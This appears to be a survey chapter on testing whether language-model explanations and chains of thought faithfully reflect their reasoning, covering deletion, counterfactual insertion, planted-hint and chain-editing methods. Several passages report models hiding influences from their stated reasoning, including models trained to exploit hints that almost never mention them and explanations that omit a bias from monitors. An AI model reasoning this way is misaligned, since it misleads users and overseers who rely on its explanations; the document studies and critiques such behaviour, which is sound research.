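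| What the application mentions | Model that adds points | Model that uses only payments |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job and missed payments | −1, refuses | refuses |
| Steady job only | +1, approves | approves |
| Missed payments only | −2, refuses | refuses |
| Neither | 0, approves | approves |

No deletion distinguishes the two models, although the claim about weighing is true of only one of them. Changing a reason's strength can distinguish them. If ten years in the same job earned +3 points, the model that adds points would approve the application with missed payments, and the other would still refuse it. Faroldi (2023), in *Subtracting Reasons in Normative Domains*, makes the corresponding distinction for reasons in general, between subtracting a reason's content and subtracting its strength, and deletion tests subtract only the content.

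### What a general metric would have to satisfy

Let $F(f, x, E, c)$ be the score that a metric gives to claim $c$ in the explanation $E$ of model $f$'s answer to input $x$. The difficulties above suggest four requirements.

1. It is defined for any prose. $F$ has a value whatever the explanation says, including claims about background knowledge, absences and processes.
2. It is paraphrase-invariant. If $E$ and $E'$ have the same meaning, then $F(f, x, E, c) = F(f, x, E', c)$.
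3. It is specific to one claim. A false claim about the process doesn't score well because a true one stands next to it.
4. It is sensitive to the model's actual process. Two models that give the same answer for different reasons can get different scores for the same explanation.

Any one of these requirements is easy to meet by itself. A metric that gave every claim a score of 0.5 would be defined for all prose and would never vary with the wording, but it would not depend on the model either. Comprehensiveness comes closer to meeting the requirements on specificity and process by covering only highlights.

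Amgoud and Cooper treat such a list in full, stating nine requirements for counterfactual explanations as formal axioms and proving which of them cannot all hold together. The paraphrase argument is weaker than such a proof. It rules out a removal test that covers unrestricted prose, gives explanations with the same meaning the same score, and needs no judge of meaning. It does not show that a sufficiently good judge is impossible, or that there is no fact about whether a prose explanation is faithful.

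Removing claims may still be workable in narrower settings. Where explanations follow templates, as in much of e-SNLI, a program can find the claims without much interpretation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends the sufficiency and comprehensiveness metrics to prose explanations for tasks that combine images and text, so these metrics can be defined for prose, even though other obstacles remain.

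For unrestricted prose, a metric's usefulness depends largely on how much the score changes when the judge changes. Young recommends that researchers report a range across several classifiers instead of a single number. If that range is small compared with the difference between faithful and unfaithful explanations, a metric can be useful even though no judge is authoritative. In Young's data, the panel-assisted classifier and Sonnet differed by 2.6 percentage points for Seed-1.6-Flash and 30.6 for Qwen3.5-27B, so a margin of error estimated on one model can't safely be applied to another.

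## Changing the input and checking what the explanation mentions

A tester can edit the input instead of the explanation, which avoids having to remove a claim from prose. She adds something to the input, so she knows exactly what it is, and checks whether it affects the model's answers. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention it. The mention can be hard to recognise, because the explanation may refer to the addition in other words.

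### The counterfactual test

Atanasova and colleagues introduced such a test and called it the counterfactual test, after the counterfactual input, an edited version of the input that shows how the model's answer changes. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input, and have the model answer and explain again.
2. Keep the case only if the answer has changed.
3. Look for the inserted words in the new explanation. If none of them appears, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

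One example comes from e-SNLI, where the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral". When the tester inserts "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit is black. But the new explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

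Some insertions were random adjectives before nouns or random adverbs before verbs. Others came from an editor, a second T5-base model trained to fill gaps with text that fits a given answer. Each method supplied four candidates at each of four positions. The table combines both methods and gives the range over four ways of training the model to explain itself. In ComVE, the model picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

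| Task | Examples where an insertion changed the answer | Share of these with no mention | Failures as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

These are historical figures for small models, and they depend on how many insertions the tester tries, since more attempts can turn up more failures. Atanasova and colleagues stress that passing the test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. They also concede that an inserted word might affect the model indirectly, by shifting its focus to another part of the input. In that case, an explanation that names the other part might be right. They assume this is rare and leave it for others to check.

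### Comparing the mentions with the size of the effect

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that a model can pass the counterfactual test without explaining anything. An explanation that repeats the whole input always mentions the inserted word, so it scores 0% unfaithfulness, even though an informative explanation also has to leave out what didn't matter.

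They also objected to counting only changed answers. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% can count as relevant, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant. Their correlational counterfactual test therefore measures how far the whole distribution of answers moves. If $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions before and after the insertion, the shift is the total variation distance:

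$$\text{TVD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't).

Suppose the bank's model approves an application, giving refusal a probability of only 0.30. The tester inserts four words, one at a time (the numbers are invented):

| Inserted word | Probability of refusal | Shift | Mentioned? |
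|---|---|---|---|
| "temporary", before "job" | 0.90 | 0.6 | yes |
| "seasonal", before "income" | 0.70 | 0.4 | yes |
| "blue", before "car" | 0.40 | 0.1 | no |
| "quiet", before "street" | 0.20 | 0.1 | no |

The average shift is 0.3, and half of the words are mentioned. For each word, we multiply the shift's difference from its average by the mention's difference from its average. These products add up to 0.4. Dividing this sum by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences gives a correlation of $0.4/\sqrt{0.18 \times 1} \approx 0.94$.

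Now suppose the explanation repeats the whole application each time. It passes the counterfactual test because it mentions "temporary" and "seasonal", the two words that changed the answer. But it also mentions the other two words, so the mentions don't vary with the size of the shift. The formula gives zero divided by zero, and the explanation doesn't show which words mattered.

The problem also arises with real explanations. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 models on e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, a commonsense question set with long explanations. When the 70-billion-parameter model answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations omitted 24.1% of the answer-changing insertions on ECQA and 29.3% on e-SNLI. ECQA therefore looks slightly better on the original test, but its correlation was only 0.083, against 0.411 for e-SNLI. The ECQA explanations tended to repeat large parts of the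 question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect.

### Models that hide their probabilities

The correlational test needs the probability of every possible answer, which isn't available for many commercial models. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) replaced the size of the shift with a yes-or-no variable for whether the top answer changed, and called the resulting correlation the phi-CCT. In experiments on 75 models, it explained 92% of the variance in the original correlational score, while the plain counterfactual test explained 9%. They also proved that explanations can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test even when which insertions they mention is statistically independent of the insertions' effects. Such explanations can score no higher than zero on either correlation.

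Both correlations are sensitive to how often insertions change the answer, which depends largely on the tester's choice of insertions. Let TPR be the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, FPR the share of harmless insertions that they mention, and $k$ the number of answer-changing insertions divided by the number of harmless ones. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(\text{TPR}\cdot k + \text{FPR})\,((1-\text{TPR})\cdot k + 1 - \text{FPR})}}$$

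On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B. To see how much this matters, take a model that gives either detailed or brief explanations, with invented rates:

| Explanations | TPR | FPR | Score if half the insertions change the answer | Score if 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The detailed explanations score better than the concise ones when insertions often change the answer and much worse when they rarely do, although neither kind of explanation has changed. For this reason, concise explanations had better correlations in the real experiments.

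A third score, F-AUROC, fixes this. The tester asks the model for explanations of several lengths, plots TPR against FPR for each, and measures the area under the outer boundary of these points. The value ranges from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1, and doesn't depend on $k$. The model in the table would score about 0.87 in both columns.

Within each model family, larger models had higher F-AUROC, and all the scores rose with accuracy on the task. But these were commonsense tasks, and Siegel and colleagues point out that on such tasks an accurate model probably has no conflict between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. The trend may not hold where people would disapprove of the model's real reasons.

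### Recognising a mention

All of these scores use string matching, with some allowance for word endings. Suppose the bank's model refuses the applicant with a temporary job and explains that "the job will not last". The program finds no mention of "temporary", so the correlation falls from 0.94 to 0.27, even though the explanation is just as faithful as before. The fall is this large because "temporary" had the largest effect.

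String matching also counts mentions that it shouldn't. If the model rejects the application and writes "the temporary job counts in the applicant's favour", the word is present, but the claim about it is wrong. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that the test ignores synonyms and that illogical explanations can score well if they contain the right words.

A language model can instead read the explanation and judge whether it refers to the insertion. It can recognise "the job will not last" as a reference to it, but the result then depends on a judge again, as expected from the paraphrase argument, and the judge's errors can be large. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used gpt-oss-20b to judge whether chains of thought acknowledged the influence of a planted hint. On 100 chains that they had also labelled by hand, its judgments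 matched their labels 80% of the time.

The other reported percentages imply that only about 16 of these chains contained an acknowledgement. The judge found 5 of the 16 and wrongly accepted 9 others. A judge that rejected every chain would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. GPT-4o did better, with 87% agreement and one false acceptance, but found only about 4 of the 16.

A judge may be more reliable for simple insertions such as "temporary", but a tester has to check a sample by hand to find out. The tester should then report how many real mentions the judge missed, as well as how often the judge agreed with the hand check overall.

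### Changing concepts instead of words

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, make the judge part of the method from the start. They note that explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's age, rather than particular words. They also object that the counterfactual test examines only explanations of edited inputs, and these may not show whether the explanation of the original input was faithful.

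Their method uses GPT-4o to list the distinct concepts in a question, identify each one's current value, suggest alternatives and assign the concept to a category such as behaviour or identity. GPT-4o then rewrites the question, either removing a concept by editing the text so that a reader can't determine its value, or replacing that value with another. It is supposed to keep everything else the same. The model under test answers each version 50 times.

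The causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average change in the distribution of answers $Y$ over the alternative values $c'$:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\big[\,P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'})\ \|\ P(Y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{C}'$ is the set of alternatives, and $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question rewritten with $c'$ in place of the current value $c$. The explanation-implied effect is the rate at which the model's explanations, for the original and rewritten questions, imply that the concept influenced the answer. GPT-4o also classifies whether each explanation implies this. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two effects across the concepts in a question. Most questions contain only a few concepts, so a statistical model pools information from the whole dataset, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

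Matton and colleagues tried the method on questions that test for social bias, which Turpin and colleagues had adapted in 2023 to elicit unfaithful explanations from models. In one example, a rich man and a low-income man volunteer for a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature, and the question is who is generally incompetent.

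| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect / implied | GPT-4o: effect / implied | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect / implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks the men were doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| Activity they signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the tasks, which had almost no effect, and never mentioned wealth, which had a large effect. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either, so a model can have a high correlation despite a serious omission. Claude's score of 0.45 is even harder to interpret because all three effects round to 0.03, which leaves almost no variation to correlate. The score is probably due in large part to the pooling, and its 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

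The models' answers to the rewritten questions are more revealing than the scores. On the original question, all three models nearly always answered that it was impossible to tell, and both GPT models said this was because the situation was ambiguous. But when the men's wealth was left out, both GPT models often chose the man asking for help, although the situation was no less ambiguous. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, which Matton and colleagues attribute to safety training. Swapping the men's wealth showed that GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was rich. Testing with only removal or only replacement would have revealed just one of these influences.

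Over 30 bias questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. The intervals overlap too much to establish a ranking (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o). Scores on 30 medical exam questions were lower, from 0.50 for GPT-3.5 to 0.30 for Claude. One of these questions describes a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

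Using the method on a new dataset requires new prompts and examples for the assistant, and GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes when rewriting the input. The method also has trouble with correlated concepts, much as deletion does when a payslip repeats the salary.

### Building a new input from the explanation

A tester can also build a new input from the explanation and predict the model's answer to it, without looking for mentions. The second test by Atanasova and colleagues does this by reconstructing an input from the stated reasons alone and checking whether the model gives its original answer, much as sufficiency does for highlights.

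One e-SNLI premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going in to work. The model answered "neutral" and explained: "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test turned this explanation into the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model now answered "entailment", which contradicts its explanation. On ComVE, where the test replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation, 23–40% of the explanations failed. On e-SNLI, the results table gives 8–10% of all test examples, though the text gives a figure of up to 14%. Since the test could rebuild fewer than half of the e-SNLI inputs, the table implies that 17–24% of those it could rebuild failed.

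Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, derive the new input and the expected answer by logic. They read an explanation as a relation between two terms, A in the hypothesis and B in the premise, and substitute one for the other:

| Original answer | Relation in the explanation | New hypothesis | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
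| Entailment | A is the same as B | B replaces A | entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | B replaces A | entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | one version for A, another for B | entailment for A, neutral for B |

Suppose a picture shows a dog running, the hypothesis is "The cat is running", and the model answers "contradiction" because "a cat is not a dog". The test then changes the hypothesis to "The dog is running". If the model still answers "contradiction", the species can't have been its whole reason. The score is one minus the distance between the model's answer and the expected answer. Computing it doesn't require a list of synonyms or a separate model trained to grade explanations.

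This method needs a program that finds the two terms and rewrites the hypothesis. In an example from Sia and colleagues, simple substitution turns "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing" when the explanation says that tire swings are usually installed outside. They therefore gave a language model, GPT-Neo, a few worked examples and had it do both steps. Its hypotheses scored 0.71 to 0.88 for similarity to human-written ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rules based on text patterns scored as low as 0.01 for some explanations of neutral answers.

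The logic also has limits. "The dog is an animal" justifies replacing "dog" with "animal" in "The dog is barking", but not in "No dog is barking", because some other animal might be barking. The derivation for contradictions assumes that the explanation is sufficient for the answer. Suppose the original hypothesis about the running dog was "The cat is asleep". "A cat is not a dog" could be one of the model's real reasons, but replacing "cat" with "dog" gives "The dog is asleep", which still contradicts the picture, so the test would penalise a true explanation for being incomplete.

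### Planted hints

Researchers disagree about the same issue in planted-hint tests, such as the one behind Young's comparison of classifiers. These tests work like the counterfactual test, but they insert a suggestion instead of an adjective. The hint can be a professor's supposed opinion or a formatting pattern that marks the suggested answer. If the answer changes, the chain of thought should acknowledge the hint.

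*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this approach and found that such features systematically influenced answers without appearing in the chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models rewarded during training for exploiting hints learned to use them more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

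The 12 models in *Lie to Me* acknowledged the same six kinds of hint at rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Rates also varied with the kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of consistency hints, which suggest that the model has already given a certain answer.

That figure should be treated with caution, however. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) again studied 12 open-weight reasoning models, and looked separately at their thinking text and their visible answers. For consistency hints, 72.2% of the influenced cases contained an acknowledgement in the thinking text but not in the answer. This is at least twice the rate in *Lie to Me*, presumably mainly because the two studies differed in what they counted as an acknowledgement.

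Because the thinking text and the answer are separate, it is also unclear which one counts as the explanation. A monitor who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hint-influenced cases, and 11.8% of those cases contained no acknowledgement in either text. The thinking text and the answer diverged in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, against 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. A bank's customer sees only the answer, so for her the explanation may well be unfaithful even if a developer would find the hint in the thinking text.

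### Unfaithful or incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava agree that models often don't mention hints in their explanations, but they don't think this proves the explanations unfaithful. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that any short account of a model's computation must omit something. They propose calling an explanation incomplete if what it reports mattered but it leaves out other things that also mattered. In their main experiments on three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every dataset and kind of hint. Other tests, which alter the chain or make the model unlearn one of the chain's steps, classified many of the same chains as faithful.

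They then asked whether a model that omits a hint once will mention it if it gets more attempts. From $n$ chains that all ended in the suggested answer, of which $c$ acknowledged the hint, they calculated the chance that $k$ randomly drawn chains include at least one acknowledgement, and averaged it over the questions:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

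This reached almost 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it with the professor hint and 16 attempts, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. More attempts made little difference with hints in metadata or black squares. Zaman and Srivastava see the rise as a sign that compression causes many omissions.

The evidence for this reading is weak. If every chain had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one acknowledgement 89% of the time, but a person who read a single chain would still usually not see one. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the steady rise is evidence against models being faithful only occasionally and at random. But the formula rises with $k$ whenever any chain acknowledges the hint. They also point to the flat curves for the other hints, but a near-zero chance of acknowledgement would produce flat curves too.

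Their other argument concerns what the chain does. They split the hint's influence into a direct effect and an effect that passes through the chain. Let $x$ and $c$ be the question without the hint and the chain the model wrote for it, $x_h$ and $c_h$ the same with the hint, and $p_h$ the probability of the suggested answer:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

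$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

For example, suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the original chain raises it to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. Removing the hint but supplying the chain the model wrote with the hint present gives 0.35, an indirect effect of 0.25. In the experiments with the professor hint on the three small models, the indirect effect was reliably above zero on every dataset, even though the chains did not mention the hint.

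So these chains influenced the answers, but they could still be inaccurate. *The Probabilities Also Matter* separates causal faithfulness, which requires that the answer depend on the reasoning text, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires that the text reflect how the model decided. The indirect effect is evidence only of causal faithfulness. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model, influenced by a hint, reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear. Such an argument could raise the probability of the suggested answer while concealing that the hint led the model to make the argument.

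How serious an omission is depends on what the reader wants to know. A bank's model might approve a loan application, but refuse it once the input includes "the branch manager is against this", and cite only the applicant's income. The income may have counted, but the explanation leaves out what changed the decision, so the applicant doesn't learn the main reason for the refusal. A reader who only wants to know whether the stated reasons played any part can't find out from the hint test, because it checks only the reason that the tester planted.

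Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between two possibilities. A model might follow a single line of reasoning that uses the hint and leave the hint out of its explanation. Or it might follow several lines at once and write down one that didn't use the hint. More attempts should produce more acknowledgements of the hint in both cases, and telling the two apart would take an experiment in which the researchers already know which lines of reasoning the model is using.

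## Changing the explanation and watching the answer

A tester can also leave the input unchanged and edit the explanation. This works only if the model answers after the explanation and can use the explanation to answer. Suppose the bank's model writes its reasons before it decides. If changing one of them turns the refusal into an approval, that reason affected the decision.

A post-hoc explanation doesn't meet this condition, because the model writes it after answering. The tester can only give the model an edited explanation $z'$ together with the input $x$ and ask for a new answer $y'$:

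$$y' \sim p(y \mid x, z')$$

This measures how the model responds to $z'$ as extra text, but the model made its original decision without any such text. Using the new answer as evidence about the old one assumes that a statement that influences the model when it appears in its input also describes what influenced the original decision.

### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited chains of thought in four ways. They illustrate the edits with the question of what 5! equals. In the original chain, the model writes out the product 1×2×3×4×5 and reaches 120.

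| Edit | The chain after the edit | Answer | Possibility under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | stops before the product is worked out | 50 | the model had settled on its answer before it finished the chain |
| Inserting a mistake | gives the product as 100 | 100 | the same |
| Paraphrasing | writes "times" instead of the sign | 120 | the wording carries hidden information |
| Filler | consists only of dots | 100 | the model benefits merely from having more text to compute over |

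If the tester cuts the chain of thought short and the answer stays the same, the answer didn't depend on the part that was removed. Lanham and colleagues call such reasoning post-hoc, even though it comes before the answer.

In the second edit, another model rewrites one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the model under test continues from there. A changed answer suggests that the model wasn't ignoring the chain. In one example, 30% of a fictional people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. The mistake changes 24% to 20%. The model then reaches 6%, which isn't among the options, and picks 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the nearest option, but 7.2% is slightly nearer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, its answer would have stayed the same and the chain would have been counted as ignored, even though the model had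 followed the mistake to 6%.

Paraphrasing serves as a control for the first two edits, which remove or corrupt content to see whether the answer changes. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the content, so the tester expects no change. If accuracy fell anyway, either the exact wording would carry information that a reader can't see, or any edit at all would disrupt the model's performance. In the second case, changes after the other edits would also be hard to interpret.

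Lanham and colleagues hid the question from the paraphrasing model so that it couldn't improve the reasoning. They also paraphrased only the beginning of each chain and let the original model finish it, since the last sentences usually state the answer. Accuracy stayed close to the original on almost all tasks, but accuracy can stay the same while some answers become wrong and others become right. The control also depends on judging whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In the paper's example, the original chain ends with the statement that being waves is the only similarity between light and sound, and the choice of option C. The paraphrase omits both the word "only" and the choice of an option.

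Filler didn't raise accuracy on any task and lowered it slightly on two, perhaps because the model had rarely seen long rows of dots in training. This is evidence that length alone doesn't help, but the model might still do unstated computation while it writes ordinary words.

### How much the answers depended on the chains

The main experiments used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tasks. The model wrote 100 chains for each question, with an average of four sentences. Let $a(t)$ be the share of chains that already lead to the final answer when the model has only the first fraction $t$ of the text. The score is the area over this curve (AOC):

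$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 a(t)\,dt$$

Suppose that the bank's model, given none of its reasons, reaches its final decision in 60% of cases, and that this rises to 80% with half of them and 100% with all of them. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.80 and the AOC is 0.20. The AOC would be zero if cutting reasons never changed the decision. For mistakes, $t$ is the share of the chain before the mistake.

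| Task | AOC, cutting short | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without and with the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68%, 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The whole chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% on ARC Easy and two other science tasks. A chain can also affect answers without improving them. On LogiQA, the chain had the second-largest effect but hardly raised accuracy, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

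Adding mistakes to the chain scored higher than cutting it short on all eight tasks. This suggests that the model sometimes follows the chain even when it could have reached the same answer without it, which is the problem of overdetermination again. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the model writes a new continuation after each mistake, and a new continuation alone can change the answer.

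Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, the chains mattered less for larger models and for easier sums. They conclude that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model. But the experiment measures how much a model's answer depends on its chain, and a model that can add two numbers without a chain may still describe the addition correctly in one. Lanham and colleagues note that whether an answer depends on the reasoning doesn't determine whether the reasoning is faithful.

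These results come from older models that did not reason at length. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) repeated the most extreme deletion, removing the whole chain of thought, on four frontier models of the time and 100 school maths problems. With one chain per problem, the chain changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash.

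With five chains per problem, the figure for Claude rose to 89%. Mehta's procedure generates and tests each chain separately, so drawing more chains should not change the average much, and the jump probably reflects a fault in the procedure. GPT-5.2 and Claude also got only 78% of these simple problems right with a single chain, so the program may have misread some answers or cut them off. The results are weak evidence about any of the four models.

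### Deleting a single step

Cutting a chain short removes everything after the cut, so it can't show which sentence mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, define dependence between individual sentences. A sentence $s_t$ depends on an earlier sentence $s_c$ if deleting $s_c$, and keeping everything else that comes before $s_t$, changes the meaning of what the model writes at position $t$:

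$$s_c \rightarrow s_t \quad \text{if and only if} \quad w_t^{-c} \not\approx w_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the sentence the model writes at position $t$ given the question and all the earlier sentences, $w_t^{-c}$ is the one it writes there without $s_c$, and $\not\approx$ means that the two differ in meaning. The model always picks its most probable next token, so the difference can't come from random sampling. A language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Levy and colleagues counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and set aside the pairs in between. They checked 200 of these judgements by hand and found no errors.

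They applied the definition to reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school maths problems, and tested whether people could identify the dependencies between sentences. Each of 80 participants answered 50 questions. Each question showed a target sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which would change the target if deleted. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, it was correct only about 40% of the time.

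In one question, a man runs sprints of 60 metres, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model writes a sentence about what it should find first instead. It might well have stated the 60 metres one sentence later, but the definition would still count the target as changed. So the poor scores show that people can't predict how a chain continues from one sentence to the next, but they are weaker evidence that people misjudge which facts the final answer depends on.

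The definition can also miss dependencies. It excludes the sentence immediately before the target because, as Levy and colleagues explain, a model that loses the last sentence of its text simply writes the same sentence again. This happens however important the sentence is. The same thing can happen less visibly elsewhere in a chain. Suppose the bank's model writes:

1. The income is 18,000.
2. The repayments would be 9,000 a year.
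3. The repayments would take half the income.

If the tester deletes sentence 3, the model can write it again or work out the proportion without writing it. If the tester deletes sentence 1, the model can work out the income from the other two sentences or read it in the application. The model might therefore still refuse whichever one sentence is deleted, even though it refused because of the income.

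When the model restated deleted content, Macar and colleagues repeated the deletion until the content stayed out of the text, but the model could still infer it silently. A changed answer is therefore much better evidence that the model used the deleted sentence than an unchanged answer is that it didn't.

### Asserting the opposite

If a model can restore whatever the tester deletes, the tester might contradict it instead. *FaithLM* (2024) introduces a test of this kind for explanations that contain facts absent from the input. A language model writes a statement $\neg E$ that means the opposite of the explanation $E$, and the tester adds it to the question $X$. The score is the change in the output:

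$$S_E = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

In the example, the question is whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers no, explaining that similar poles push each other away. The tester adds that similar poles pull each other closer, and the answer becomes yes.

However, contradicting the claim does more than remove it. Removal would leave open how similar poles behave, as Yablo's distinction between cancelling and negating implies, while the added sentence practically states the other answer. A model that had guessed "no" without considering poles would probably change its answer too.

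*FaithLM* makes this problem worse by the way it produced its explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2 explained the answers of two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, from the question and answer alone. The explaining model then rewrote each explanation for up to 20 rounds, using the earlier attempts and their scores, and stopped as soon as the explanation's opposite changed the smaller model's answer. Scores rose over the rounds, as expected when the search is for statements whose opposites affect the answer. The final explanations were also closer to the reference explanations in the commonsense set ECQA, but that similarity is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

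A low score is ambiguous too. If the tester adds "the income is high" to an application that gives a salary of 18,000, the model may ignore the addition because it conflicts with the application, even if the income decided the case. Sometimes the added statement doesn't contradict the explanation. In a check on 100 sampled cases, trained classifiers judged that at most 86% of the contrary statements for ECQA did so, and at most 82% for COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect.

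### Rewriting the explanation to support another answer

A related test grew out of one that edits the input. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) asked a model to judge a résumé, make a small edit that would reverse its judgement, and then judge the edited version. If the judgement changed as requested, the edit counted as a faithful explanation. The last step needs a new session, since the model might otherwise reverse its judgement only because the request is in the conversation. Madsen and colleagues told the models not to add reasons in prose, because the method could not verify those reasons.

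Even when the test edits the input, a model can pass without any self-knowledge. Madsen and colleagues note that it could do so by imitating people well enough both when judging and when editing. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on ten models with between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. Successful reversals rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. They take this to mean that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, but a model that is better at turning a favourable review into a hostile one would also reverse its own verdict more often.

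In one condition, the models first identified the reasons for their prediction, then edited the text based on them. These edits were smaller and agreed better with the evidence people had marked, but they reversed the prediction less often. The reasons the models named were apparently more plausible than useful for finding what would change the answer.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to prose. They edit the model's explanation just enough to support a different answer. In a separate session, the model answers the question again with the edited explanation as context. If it switches to the intended answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

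Suppose the bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but its explanation was that her income was too low. The tester changes the explanation to "the income is high enough for a loan of this size". The model may well approve the loan because the edited text supports approval, and the false explanation would then pass the test. A model that always gives the answer its context supports would pass with any explanation, even one written for a different applicant.

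To estimate how much of a score comes from the model following its context, a tester can also edit explanations that the model never gave. Suppose edits to the model's own explanations change its decision in 80% of cases, and edits to explanations borrowed from other applications change it in 75%. Then only 5 percentage points of the score are specific to the model's explanations of its own decisions. The borrowed explanations serve as a baseline, as random deletions do for highlights.

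In their main experiments, Dhaini and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered incorrectly and had it explain the correct answer instead of its own. Such an explanation does not describe a decision the model made, so passing the test can show only that the model follows the edited text, not that the explanation is faithful.

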